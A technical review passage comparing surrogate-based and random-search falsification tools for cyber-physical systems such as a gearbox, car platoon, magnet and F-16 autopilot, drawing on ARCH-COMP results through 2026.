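An iteration of S-TaLiRo searching the satellite simulator directly took 8,336 seconds on average. ARIsTEO's first iteration, which includes the training run, took 16,902 seconds, and later ones took 9,865. The surrogate work therefore added about 18% to the time for each later iteration. In the time ARIsTEO needs for 5 iterations, S-TaLiRo can do about 7, and in the time for 15 it can do about 19. The researchers compared the tools at six such time budgets, with 100 searches each. The table gives the average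 share of searches that found a violation.

| Model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel controller | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care controller | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, two inputs | 7% | 8% |

On average, ARIsTEO's falsification rate was 24 percentage points higher than S-TaLiRo's. Almost three-quarters of that gain came from the gearbox. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the smart-home models were hard to approximate because they have more outputs and shorter simulations. ARIsTEO's estimated running time averaged 19 hours, compared with 25 for S-TaLiRo, and Menghi and colleagues report an average saving of 31%. The time saving was statistically significant only for the gearbox and the health-care controller.

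S-TaLiRo had only 7 to 19 simulations per search, too few for any optimiser to learn much. It was probably doing little better than random sampling, though the study did not compare the two. ARIsTEO also had the advantage of using the configuration that had performed best on these same five models.

### The satellite result

For the satellite, the researchers tested three versions of the pointing requirement, each with a wide and a more realistic range of temperatures. ARIsTEO found a violation for all six combinations in its first iteration, taking about four hours each, roughly the time for the training run, the surrogate search and one checking run. They gave S-TaLiRo four hours on each of the four combinations involving the two most critical requirements, and it found no violations. Each tool ran twice on every combination it was tested on.

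Four hours allowed S-TaLiRo only about two simulations, so its failure shows little about how it would do with a normal budget. Its results do show that violations were not common, because its eight searches began with eight separate inputs and all of them passed. If a third of all inputs failed, eight passes would occur only 4% of the time, and a single guess for each of the four combinations would succeed on all four only about 1 time in 80. The surrogate therefore almost certainly helped ARIsTEO choose the right inputs. An engineer might have done as well by setting all the temperatures to their highest or lowest values, which would also take only two simulations.

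### Three years of competition results

ARIsTEO entered ARCH-COMP in 2020, 2021 and 2022, each time with an ARX model (n = m = k = 2) and a limit of 300 simulations per search. Nejati and colleagues, who include some of ARIsTEO's developers, compared the three years' results and traced several early successes to mistakes in how they had set up the tool.

ARIsTEO's 2020 result on CC4, the requirement on the gap between the last two cars in the column of five, came from a sign error. Someone had written the gap as y₄ − y₅ instead of y₅ − y₄, and any simulation violates that version immediately. ARIsTEO therefore violated the requirement in all 50 searches, with a single simulation each. With fixed-format inputs, four of the six other tool configurations never violated CC4. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) called it remarkable that ARIsTEO and two other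 tools needed so few simulations on requirements that were difficult for the rest.

| Requirement | Mistake | Searches with a violation, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC4: gap between the last two cars | Variables swapped, and simulation stopped at 30 s instead of 100 s | 50 of 50 (2020) | 0 of 50 (2021), 0 of 10 (2022) |
| SC: steam condenser pressure stays within limits | 100 s and 12 control points instead of 35 s and 20 | 50 of 50 (2020) | 0 of 50 (2021), 0 of 10 (2022) |
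| AFC33: fuel controller at high throttle | Wrong throttle range (2020), control points in the wrong order (2021) | 50 of 50 in both years | 0 of 10 (2022) |
| NNx: position of a levitating magnet | Input range of a different requirement | 50 of 50 (2021) | 0 of 10 (2022) |
| NN: the magnet settles near its target | Checked up to 18 s instead of 37 s | 50 of 50 in both years | 10 of 10 with fixed-format inputs, 1 of 10 with free-format inputs (2022) |

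Correcting the time bound should have made failures easier to find, because a run that violates the requirement within 18 seconds also violates it within 37. The mistake therefore cannot explain by itself why results for NN got worse. The surrogate may have been less accurate later in the run and predicted spurious failures there.

The competition began checking submitted inputs independently in 2021. According to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021), the checks also uncovered set-up mistakes for other tools, including wrong time bounds and an incorrectly copied requirement, but found no sign of cheating. The checks still confirmed all 50 of ARIsTEO's inputs for NNx, although these came from the wrong range.

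### Which results held

ARIsTEO found violations of the gearbox's engine-speed limit (AT2) and of three requirements on the column of cars (CC1, CC2 and CC3) in every search, across all three years and both input formats. It consistently failed to violate the gearbox's speed limit of 120 (AT1).

Nejati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences to chance, but some are too large for chance to explain. AT6b requires the speed to stay below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. With free-format inputs, ARIsTEO found a violation in 50 of 50 searches in 2020, 49 of 50 in 2021 and 4 of 10 in 2022. Even if the true success rate were 90%, a set of ten searches would have four or fewer successes only about once in 7,000 sets. On AT52, which concerns second gear, the average number of simulations with fixed-format inputs rose from 3.5 in 2021 to 74.7 in 2022. With free-format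 inputs, CC2 took exactly one simulation in every search in 2020 and an average of 9.2 in 2021. CC2 involves the same two cars as CC4, so it may have had the same mistake.

A random-search baseline would have exposed the CC4 mistake, because random inputs would also have triggered a failure on the first try. The competition's tables first included such a baseline in the *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022). With fixed-format inputs, ARIsTEO needed 9.1 simulations on CC1 against 16.4 for random search, 21.1 against 37.4 on CC5, and 117 against 277 on NN. On NNx, random search succeeded in all ten runs, after 713 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO found no failure in ten runs of 300 simulations each.

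If each unsuccessful ARIsTEO search is counted as 300 simulations, ARIsTEO needed fewer simulations per failure than random search on 12 of 14 fixed-format requirements. These are the requirements, excluding the fuel controller's, on which ARIsTEO found failures and random search succeeded in every run. The difference was usually small, and at the median random search needed about 1.2 times as many simulations. The averages are rough because each comes from ten searches or fewer. ARIsTEO's counts also seem to leave out its training run, since some of its averages are as low as 1.0.

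On the satellite simulator, each ARIsTEO iteration takes about 1.2 times as long as a plain simulation, so a typical saving of this size would disappear. The saving would matter only on a simulator so slow that the surrogate's own computing time was negligible. With free-format inputs, the results were more mixed. Random search violated NN in all ten runs, after 38.6 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO did so only once, after 299.

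These figures are much less favourable than the original ones. The competition did not exactly repeat the original experiment, since it used ARX instead of the Box-Jenkins model and had different requirements and budgets. But it suggests that the large gain on the gearbox in the original study does not carry over to most requirements. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues list the same ARX settings for ARIsTEO, this time with a limit of 1,500 simulations.

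### When a linear surrogate is likely to mislead

A linear model responds to a given change in input the same way in every state, but the same throttle accelerates a car much more in first gear than in fourth. An ARX model has one set of weights for all gears, so the fitted weights are a compromise that depends on how long the training runs spent in each. It also cannot represent the gear properly, because it predicts values such as 2.6 for a signal that can only be a whole number.

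Saturation causes a different error in the surrogate. An actuator such as a motor or a valve has a maximum output, and once it reaches that maximum, larger commands from the controller have no effect. A surrogate fitted only to runs below the limit will predict that the controller can correct a large deviation as effectively as a small one, so it will miss failures that occur because the actuator is already at its maximum output.

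Refitting helps only if the model's structure can describe the system. ARIsTEO adds data but keeps the same structure, so if the system switches between modes, more runs only change the fitted model's compromise between them. Menghi and colleagues considered changing the structure during the search, but thought this could do more harm than good unless the engineers know the system well.

A linear surrogate can be useful even when the system is far from linear, because it only has to guide the search to the right inputs. For piecewise constant inputs, each output of an ARX model is a weighted sum of the control points plus a constant, so it is highest at a corner of the input space, where every control point is at its minimum or maximum. If the requirement is an upper limit on a signal, this corner is the surrogate's worst case, and real failures often lie in corners too. This may be why ARIsTEO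 did so well on the gearbox in the original study, despite the gear changes.

But then ARIsTEO should also have violated AT1, which fails at full throttle with no braking. None of its 220 searches over the three years did. One likely reason is that the surrogate search stops at the first input with a predicted violation. If the linear model overestimates the speed at high throttle, the search can stop well short of full throttle, at an input that keeps the car below 120 in the real model. The real margin is also tiny, since even constant full throttle lowers the robustness to only −0.21. The surrogate's top speed would have to be accurate to within about 0.2% to distinguish a violation from a near miss. Searching for the lowest predicted robustness, instead of stopping at the first negative value, would probably lead ARIsTEO to full throttle with no braking.

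More flexible models did not help in the original comparison. It included a nonlinear version of ARX and Hammerstein-Wiener models, which can represent saturation by placing a nonlinear function before and after a linear one. Averaged over the five quick models, every nonlinear setting did worse than one of the two best linear settings. With so few runs to learn from, a more flexible model may fit the training data but predict badly on new inputs.

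A tester can check whether the surrogate's structure is unsuitable without extra simulations, by comparing the output signal from each check on the real model with the surrogate's prediction for the same input. If the two still differ greatly after several refits, more data will probably not help, and it makes sense to try a structure that can represent nonlinear dynamics, such as a neural network or a Koopman model.

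## Working backwards from a learned model to a failing input

ARIsTEO's surrogate runs quickly, but ARIsTEO still searches it by trying one input after another. Some kinds of model make this unnecessary. A path through a decision tree lists the input ranges that lead to a given prediction, and for a linear model a solver can compute the input with the lowest robustness. The methods below use surrogates like these to work out an input that should fail, then simulate the real system on that input.

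### Reading input ranges off a decision tree

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool with two such methods. One of them, DTFal, uses a regression tree, which divides the input space by a series of yes/no conditions and predicts one number for each resulting region, or leaf.

1. Simulate a set of random inputs and compute the robustness of each run.
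2. Fit a tree that predicts robustness from the initial state and the control points. The prediction for a leaf is the average robustness of the training runs in it.
3. Pick the leaves with a negative prediction. If there are none, pick the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero.
4. Follow the path from that leaf back to the top of the tree and collect the conditions along it. Together they give a range for each input.
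5. Simulate random inputs from within those ranges, and stop if enough of them fail.
6. Otherwise add the new runs to the data, refit the tree and return to step 3. The experiments allowed one refit.

As a small example, suppose a tester wants to violate the gearbox's speed limit of 120, holds throttle and brake constant during each run, and has seven runs:

| Throttle | Brake | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
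| 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 40 | 250 | 95 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 75 | 40 | 15 |
| 80 | 280 | 55 |
| 90 | 200 | 50 |
| 95 | 20 | 5 |

The fitting algorithm tries every possible split and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error around the averages on either side. Here it splits first at a throttle of 62.5, and then splits the four high-throttle runs at a brake value of 120. If it stops there, the tree has three leaves:

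| Conditions on the path | Runs | Predicted robustness |
|---|---|---|
| throttle ≤ 62.5 | 3 | 88.3 |
| throttle > 62.5 and brake > 120 | 2 | 52.5 |
| throttle > 62.5 and brake ≤ 120 | 2 | 10 |

No prediction is negative, so DTFal picks the leaf with a prediction of 10 and draws its next inputs with the throttle between 62.5 and 100 and the brake between 0 and 120. These ranges cover 14% of the input space. If all the failures lie there, each draw is about seven times as likely to hit one as before.

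A leaf predicts the average of its training runs, so its prediction can be negative only if at least one of those runs already violated the requirement. A tester who wanted a single failure could have stopped at that run. The tree can therefore speed up the search for a first failure only when every training run has passed and DTFal falls back on the leaf with the prediction closest to zero.

### DTFal against random search

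Kundu and colleagues tried DTFal on 37 requirements, with ten searches each and a limit of one hour. It violated 33 of them, 32 in every search. One of the four failures was AT1, the speed limit in the example. (Another table in the same work lists ten successes on AT1, but without a number of simulations.)

The researchers compare DTFal's simulation counts with those of the tools in the 2024 competition, and the figures in the table's unlabelled first column match the competition's uniform random search. DTFal and random search both succeeded every time on 14 requirements. The researchers give DTFal's simulation count for 13 of these, and it needed more simulations than random search on nine. On AT53, which concerns third gear, random search took 1.5 simulations and DTFal took 53.1, evidently because DTFal made about 50 training runs before proposing anything.

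Two of DTFal's four wins are also doubtful. On AT52 it needed 52.8 simulations against 74.1, and on the fuel-controller requirement AFC29 it needed 21 against 25.1. But Kundu and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations per requirement in their set-up, and 5.55% of inputs violated AT52 and 7.95% violated AFC29. At those rates, random search would need about 18 simulations for AT52 and 13 for AFC29.

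DTFal did better where failures were rare. In one test of a navigation model, only about 3 random inputs in 100,000 fail, yet DTFal found a failure in all ten searches, taking 148 seconds on average. On AFC33, another fuel-controller requirement, it needed 21 simulations, while the competition's random search found nothing in 15,000. This result is harder to explain, because a tree fitted to about 20 passing runs should not normally find so rare a failure every time. The two set-ups may have differed. The failing inputs seem valid, since Khandait and colleagues report that the validator confirmed all ten that FlexiFal submitted for AFC33 in 2026.

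The tree is most useful to a tester who wants many failures. On the F-16 autopilot, DTFal found one failure with 400 simulations and 50 failures with 500. About half of the extra 100 simulations produced failures, so failures were common in the ranges it had found.

Fitting and searching the tree takes little time. On AT6b, for example, generating the data took 66 of the 72 seconds. But the researchers chose the size of the training set for each requirement by trial and error, making it as small as they could while the search still succeeded. The published counts exclude these trial runs, which a tester with a new system would also have to make.

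### Searching a neural network for a violation

FlexiFal's other method, NNFal, trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the initial state, the input signal and the time. It then looks for an input that takes the network's output into an unsafe region. It can do this with projected gradient descent, a technique for fooling image classifiers. This computes how the output changes with each input, adjusts the inputs slightly to move the output towards the unsafe region, moves any value outside its allowed range back to the limit, and repeats. NNFal can instead use a verifier such as Nnenum, which works through the network's linear pieces. Given enough time, a verifier either finds a violating input or proves that the network has none.

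Such a proof covers only the network, and NNFal does little to make the network more accurate. If an input predicted to fail passes in the real simulator, NNFal excludes that input and searches again without retraining the network. The prediction error remains, so the next input it finds may be very close to the one it excluded.

NNFal handles only requirements that the system never enter a given region, and it found violations of 14 of the 37. Nnenum was usually faster, but gradient descent was better at finding rare failures. It found the rare navigation failure in five of ten searches, while Nnenum ran out of time. NNFal also found a violation of AT1, on which DTFal had timed out, but in only one of ten searches.

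The reported search times exclude data generation and training. For the gearbox, generating 10 million rows of data took 1,251 seconds and training took four hours. DTFal's timings imply about 0.28 seconds per gearbox simulation, so the data represent roughly 4,500 simulations, three times the competition's budget for a whole search. The same network can be reused for many requirements, but the data are out of date once the system changes, for example when the controller is modified.

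### Koopman models: FReaK

FReaK, the tool from Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, needs far less data. Its surrogate is linear, like ARIsTEO's ARX model, but it is linear in a longer list of quantities computed from the state. Take a system with the update rules

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + x₁(t)².

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. If the model also tracks z = x₁², then z(t+1) = 0.81 z(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + z(t), and every update rule is linear. A model that adds quantities like z to make the dynamics linear is called a Koopman model. For most real systems, no finite list of extra quantities makes the dynamics exactly linear, so the fitted model is an approximation.

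Because the surrogate is linear, FReaK can compute all the states it can reach and then the trajectory with the lowest robustness among them. It does this with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables represent the choices in the requirement. For example, to violate "always below 120", the solver has to choose when the speed is too high, which takes a yes/no variable for each time step. FReaK then simulates the resulting input on the real system. If the run passes, FReaK adds it to the training data and refits the model.

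Bak and colleagues report that FReaK was expected to need fewer simulations than every tool in the 2022 competition on 16 of 19 benchmarks. On AT1, where ARIsTEO never succeeded, FReaK found a violation in all ten searches, after an average of 4.5 simulations. One likely reason is that FReaK looks for the lowest predicted robustness instead of stopping at the first predicted violation.

The solver can take a long time because its work may grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables. On AT6b, FReaK needed 17.4 simulations and random search needed 472.2. By the break-even formula, FReaK saves time there if its own work per simulation takes less than about 26 times as long as the simulation, or roughly 13 seconds on a gearbox model that runs in half a second. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the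 robustness formula with a weighted version that needs no yes/no variables. It also weights the data when fitting the model, to compensate for the model's errors, and reports less computation and fewer simulations.

### From a neural network to a formula

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* introduces FalConN, which keeps the dynamics nonlinear. It first fits a neural differential equation,

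dx/dt = f_known(x, u, t) + f_θ(x, u, t),

where x is the state, u the input, f_known any physics the tester can write down, and f_θ a small neural network that learns the rest. The experiments left f_known at zero.

FalConN then looks for a short formula, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines, that behaves like the network. It keeps the candidate that best reproduces whole trajectories. In one case, a formula of complexity 23 reproduced them better than one of complexity 30 that had matched the derivatives more closely. With a formula, a solver can compute exact gradients, and it treats the search as an optimal-control problem in which it chooses the input at every time step to minimize robustness.

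The solver needs smooth functions, so FalConN replaces each minimum in the robustness rules with

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)).

A larger k makes the smoothed minimum more accurate but harder to optimise. FalConN uses k = 2, which makes the smoothed minimum of ten equal margins 1.15 too low. In the test system, a levitating magnet whose target position varies between 1 and 3, an error of that size could by itself produce a spurious failure. The solver also finds only local minima, and most of FalConN's extra iterations came from the solver failing to finish rather than from a bad model. When a suspected failure turns out to pass, FalConN adds the run to the training data and retrains the network from scratch.

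FalConN found a violation of NN, the requirement that the magnet settle near its target, in all ten searches, using 3 experiments on average. The competition's random search needed 38.6 with free-format inputs and 277.2 with the fixed format. With a looser tolerance, FalConN needed 2.4 experiments, compared with 30.9 and 534 for FReaK. For NNx, which concerns the magnet's first three seconds, FalConN found a violation in six of ten searches within its budget of 10 experiments.

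These comparisons are unfair to the other tools because FalConN could change the target every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, while the competition requires at least 3 seconds between jumps in its free format and exactly three constant segments in its fixed one. The failing inputs for NN change the target rapidly, so the magnet never settles. A random signal that jumped every 0.2 seconds would probably violate NN too, perhaps on the first try, but the study did not include this baseline. The result shows that the model can be accurate after very few runs, but not that FalConN needs fewer runs than random search.

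### Training a generator of failing tests

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) describes OGAN, a method that uses two networks. The discriminator predicts robustness on a scale from 0 (violated) to 1, and the generator learns to turn 20 random numbers into a test input.

OGAN begins with 75 uniform random tests and trains the discriminator on them. It then passes the generator's test inputs to the discriminator and adjusts the generator's weights until the predicted robustness approaches zero. Next it draws inputs from the generator until one has a low enough predicted robustness, relaxing the threshold from 0.05 on the first draw to 0.40 on the tenth. It simulates that input, adds the result to the data and trains both networks again from scratch.

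The researchers compared OGAN with uniform random search in 50 searches per requirement, each limited to 300 simulations, including the 75 initial tests.

| Requirement | Random search | OGAN |
|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0% | 82% |
| AT6b: speed stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 16% | 100% |
| Speed stays below 80 for 30 s if the engine stays below 4,500 rpm | 86% | 88% |
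| Speed leaves the band from 50 to 60 at some point between 10 and 30 s | 12% | 48% |
| NN: the magnet settles near its target | 86% | 98% |
| F-16: the aircraft never hits the ground | 0% | 36% |
| Pacemaker: the number of beats stays within limits | 32% | 92% |

OGAN clearly beats random search on the harder requirements, but it compares less favourably with CMA-ES, an optimiser that does not use a learned model. Published figures for CMA-ES with the same budget cover three of the gearbox requirements, and CMA-ES had a higher success rate than OGAN on all three. It succeeded every time on the speed band. On one of the other two, it needed 46.7 simulations on average, fewer than OGAN uses before it starts training.

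Training the networks usually took longer than running the tests. A search on AT6b took 236 seconds with OGAN and 134.5 with random search, but random search succeeded so rarely that it took about 840 seconds per failure. On the 4,500 rpm requirement, where both methods nearly always succeeded, OGAN took about 306 seconds per failure and random search about 106.

The discriminator was surprisingly inaccurate. On AT6b its average error was 0.29 on test inputs spread evenly over the range of robustness, while always guessing the middle of that range would give an average error of at most 0.25. The discriminator was still useful because the generator needs only a rough indication of where robustness is low. The tests the generator proposed also improved the discriminator in that region. When Peltomäki and Porres trained the discriminator on random tests instead, the success rate on the speed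 band fell from 48% to 4%, but the change made no clear difference on AT1.

OGAN is part of stgem, an open-source Python library. A tester can connect stgem to a Python class, a Simulink model or an external program, and can combine search methods, such as random sampling followed by OGAN. The library also includes WOGAN, a related generator that looks for many different failures instead of one.

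### Exact answers from inexact models

The table below gives the average number of simulations in successful searches with the competition's fixed input format. Each figure comes from ten searches, all successful unless marked otherwise. Random search on the F-16 instead had 50 searches of 300 simulations each.

| Requirement | Random search | DTFal | FReaK | OGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit of 120 | none | none | 4.5 | 185.8 |
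| AT53: third gear | 1.5 | 53.1 | 3.9 | – |
| AT54: fourth gear | 47.9 | not given | 103 | – |
| AT6a: speed below 35 at low engine speed | 156.6 | 197.9 | 24.6 | 74.2 |
| AT6b: speed below 50 at low engine speed | 472.2 | 314.2 | 17.4 | 128.3 |
| CC4: gap between the last two cars | none | none | 1,349.9 | none |
| CC5: gaps at both ends of the column | 37.4 | 523.1 | 47.5 | – |
| F-16: never hits the ground | none | 371.7 | none | 612.1 (7 of 10) |

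FReaK's low simulation counts appear to include its training data. On NN with free-format inputs, its mean and median are both 2.0, which fits one random run followed by one correct proposal. FalConN also starts from a single run, but its published algorithm leaves that run out of the count, so its averages may be one too low. DTFal and OGAN count their training runs, which explains much of their disadvantage on easy requirements. A tester could avoid most of this disadvantage by checking each training run for a violation and stopping at the first. OGAN appears to do this, since its mean of 74.2 on AT6a is below the 75 runs it needs before training, so many of those searches must have ended before any network was trained.

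FReaK and FalConN, like ARIsTEO, model the system's dynamics, so they can start from a single run. This gives them an advantage over DTFal and OGAN only while the model's structure suits the system. FReaK computes the exact minimum of its surrogate, but on AT54, where the outcome depends on gear changes, it needed twice as many simulations as random search. Finding the exact minimum can make a poor model more misleading, because the lowest prediction is often at an input where the model's prediction is too low. Simulating that input corrects the error there, but the next minimum may be due to another error elsewhere.

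On the F-16, FReaK found no failing input, while DTFal found one in every search and OGAN in seven of ten. Learning how robustness, a single number, depends on three starting angles is probably much easier than learning a dynamics model, which has to reproduce 16 state variables and an autopilot that switches between manoeuvres. Peltomäki and Porres found that versions of the F-16 model can behave very differently, so part of the difference in results may also come from the simulators.

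## The 2026 falsification competition: surrogates against random search

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because simulators, input formats and budgets differ. ARCH-COMP's falsification category reduces this problem by having every team test the same models under common rules. Eight tools entered in 2026, and the results tables include uniform random search as a baseline.

### Models and rules

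Khandait and colleagues list 30 requirements. Ten are for the gearbox, six for the column of five cars, three for the engine's fuel controller and three for the levitating magnet. The F-16 autopilot, a steam condenser and a pacemaker have one each. The other five are for synthetic models, which a program called FalBenchGen trains on signals that satisfy a chosen STL formula.

Each team runs ten searches per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. In the free format, teams choose the signal shape, but the choice must be "reasonable" and must not rely on knowing the solution. In the fixed format, signals have 20 segments of five seconds for the cars and exactly three segments for the magnet.

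An organiser re-simulates the submitted inputs with the competition's validator, which does not yet cover the F-16 or the synthetic models. The validator rejected magnet inputs from two tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA. It had done the same a year earlier, and Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) checked those inputs by hand and found them correct (*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

### What each tool learns

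| Tool | What it learns from earlier simulations | Surrogate? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | a linear model of the output signals | yes | both |
| FlexiFal | a decision tree that predicts robustness | yes | fixed |
| ConBO-LS | Gaussian processes that predict robustness | yes | both |
| FalCAuN | an automaton that imitates the system | yes | free |
| ForeSee | which part of the requirement to work on | no | both |
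| ATheNA | nothing beyond the current point of its random walk | no | both |
| CRLFal | a policy for choosing the next input value during a run | no | fixed |
| GLLMPro | nothing permanent; a language model reads the past results | no | fixed |

ConBO-LS entered as part of the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, which also contains Part-X.

### FalCAuN: learning an automaton

Masaki Waga introduced FalCAuN in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*. Its surrogate is a Mealy machine, an automaton with a finite number of states. Each input symbol makes the machine give an output symbol and move to its next state. The search works as follows:

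1. Allow only a few input values at fixed times. For the gearbox in 2026, the throttle is 0, 50 or 100 and the brake 0 or 325, with a new choice every two seconds. That gives six input symbols. The output symbols record facts such as whether the speed is above 120.
2. Simulate sequences of these symbols and build an automaton that reproduces the outputs.
3. Use a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of the automaton, to look for a sequence that violates the requirement.
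4. Simulate that sequence on the real model. If the failure is spurious, correct the automaton and return to step 3.
5. If the automaton has no violation, search for an input on which it disagrees with the real model, favouring inputs with low robustness. Use any disagreement to correct the automaton.

The automaton does not depend on a particular requirement, so the same automaton can be used to test many. In Waga's experiments on 18 similar gearbox requirements, FalCAuN found violations of all 18 in about three minutes. CMA-ES also found violations of all 18 but took over twelve minutes, because it started afresh for each requirement. Pure random sampling found violations of 12. On another 12 requirements about gear changes, FalCAuN found violations of all 12, CMA-ES of nine and random sampling of none.

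Robustness contributed little to this gain. When step 5 chose its inputs at random, the method still violated 8.8 of nine speed limits on average, compared with 9.0 when robustness guided the choice and 5.7 for pure random sampling. Most of the gain must therefore come from the automaton or the coarse input values.

Reusing an automaton on new requirements worked badly unless FalCAuN corrected it further. Waga took ten automata learned for one set of requirements and checked them against four others. The model checker found 34 violations, but only five occurred on the real model, and most of the rest were near misses.

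In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN found a violation of the speed limit of 120 (AT1) in all ten searches, after 448 simulations, while random search never found one. A violation needs full throttle and no braking at about eleven control points in a row. Random draws from the six input symbols would produce that sequence about once in 360 million tries, so restricting the inputs to those symbols does not explain FalCAuN's success.

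FalCAuN needed more simulations than random search on most other requirements. On the gearbox's engine-speed limit (AT2), for example, it took 128 simulations and random search took 7.6. FalCAuN's counts may include work shared between requirements, since AT1 took 448 simulations and AT6c took 449. Its mean and median are equal on every requirement it violated, so its ten searches were probably identical, in which case they don't show how much its results vary between runs.

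FalCAuN also ignores some behaviour between control points, so some of the failures it reports are not failures under the exact STL rules. The validator did not confirm the violations it reported for CC4, the requirement on the gap between the last two cars.

### The four tools without a surrogate

ForeSee addresses the scale problem that Zhang and colleagues tackled with a bandit algorithm. It measures one part of the requirement numerically and treats other parts as true or false, so a margin in rpm cannot hide a margin in speed. Monte Carlo tree search tries different parts and returns more often to those that looked promising. CMA-ES then lowers the robustness of the chosen part.

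ATheNA uses simulated annealing, and its fitness function is a weighted average of robustness and a handwritten formula. The developers wrote these formulas after reverse-engineering each model. For AT1, the formula has 60% of the weight and rewards high throttle and low braking, which is very close to the input that violates the requirement. ATheNA still found no violation in 20 searches. Violating AT1 requires full throttle, and a random walk through ten or so numbers can easily come close to that without reaching it.

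CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It builds the input signal piece by piece while the simulation runs. After each piece, a monitor calculates how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, and this number is the reward. One neural network chooses the next input value from the system's current state, and another predicts the reward that will follow. The second network resembles a surrogate, but it scores single steps within a run rather than complete inputs.

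*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already applied reinforcement learning to falsification, because the learner can react to the system immediately. CRLFal adds a more detailed reward. Its team gave it only 100 simulations per search.

GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to generate inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the original signal names, the allowed ranges and the robustness of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight candidates at a time, and GLLMPro discards invalid or repeated ones before simulation, so they do not count towards the budget.

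### Results by difficulty

The table covers 16 requirements in the fixed format, ordered roughly by how hard they were for random search. Each cell gives the mean number of simulations in successful searches, with the number of successes in brackets if it was below ten. A dash means there is no result.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | FlexiFal | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | ATheNA | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
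|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT53: third gear | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 13.1 | 13 | 1.7 |
| CC1: last gap stays at or below 40 | 16.4 | 8.5 | 192 | 18.0 | 38.8 | 32.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2: engine-speed limit | 18.8 | 22.2 | 64 | 13.7 | 52.4 (7) | 83.4 | 20.7 | 1 |
| AT51: first gear | 20.5 | 13.5 | 77.5 | 10.1 | 34.0 | 85.9 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| CC5: gaps at both ends | 37.4 | 33.4 | 450 | 32.2 | 52.2 | 91.9 | 4.5 | 250.9 (7) |
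| AT54: fourth gear | 47.9 | 31.4 | 102.5 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 119.0 | 23.3 | 161 |
| AT52: second gear | 74.1 | 8.5 | 75 | 67.8 | 51.2 | 30.9 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| AT6abc: AT6a, AT6b and AT6c together | 149.0 | 568.3 (6) | 200 | 239.2 | 163.2 | 204.8 | 42.8 | 350.8 |
| AT6a: speed below 35 at low engine speed | 156.6 | 269.9 | 228 | 304.5 | 108.2 | 130.9 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| NN: magnet settles | 277.2 | 129.2 | – | 75.9 | 126.6 | 52.9 | – | 158.2 |
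| AT6b: speed below 50 at low engine speed | 472.2 | 981.8 (4) | 265 | 782.2 (6) | 252.4 | 293.6 (9) | 53.3 | 316.7 (9) |
| NNx: magnet's first three seconds | 457.1 (8) | 141.5 | – | 143.7 | none | 227.6 | – | – |
| CCx: all gaps above 7.5 | 396.7 (6) | 231.4 (8) | 1,100 | 244.2 | 102.3 | 46.7 (3) | 39.8 | – |
| PM: pacemaker | 575.8 (6) | 783.6 (7) | – | 201.0 | none | 129.7 | – | 4.8 |
| AT1: speed limit of 120 | none | none | – | 1,131.7 (5) | 472.6 (8) | none | 30.7 | 1 |
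| CC4: last gap regularly reaches 8 | none | none | – | 1,387.3 (1) | 522.8 (8) | 557 (1) | 43.6 (8) | – |

Averages over ten searches vary a lot by chance. If two teams each ran the same random search ten times, one average would be at least 2.5 times the other about one time in twenty. ConBO-LS provides a rough check of this. It samples 100 points before using its surrogate, so its averages for AT51 and AT2 come largely or entirely from sampling without a model. On AT51 it needed an average of 10.1 simulations and random search needed 20.5, a twofold difference that learning did not cause.

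Random search needed fewer than 50 simulations on nine fixed-format requirements, including the first six in the table, so a surrogate could save little there. ARIsTEO was within a factor of 2.5 of random search on eight of the nine. On the other, a fuel-controller requirement (AFC29), it needed 3.5 simulations, compared with 25.1 for random search. FlexiFal was slower than random search on all those it attempted, mostly because it simulates a whole training set first.

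Among the requirements of medium difficulty, AT6b had the most striking result. Random search violated it in all ten searches, ConBO-LS in six of ten and ARIsTEO in four of ten. A gap as large as the one between random search and ConBO-LS would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and one as large as the gap between random search and ARIsTEO about one time in ninety. If each failed search counts as 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO used about 3,200 simulations per violation and random search used 472.

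The form of the requirement probably explains this. AT6b is violated when the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds and the car exceeds 50 within the first eight. Most inputs push the engine above 3,000 rpm, and robustness then measures only the excess. A search that reduces this number will tend to lower the throttle, which also slows the car and makes it less likely to exceed 50. Random search avoids this problem. ForeSee was designed for such conflicts and succeeded every time, though its average of 252.4 is not clearly better than random search's.

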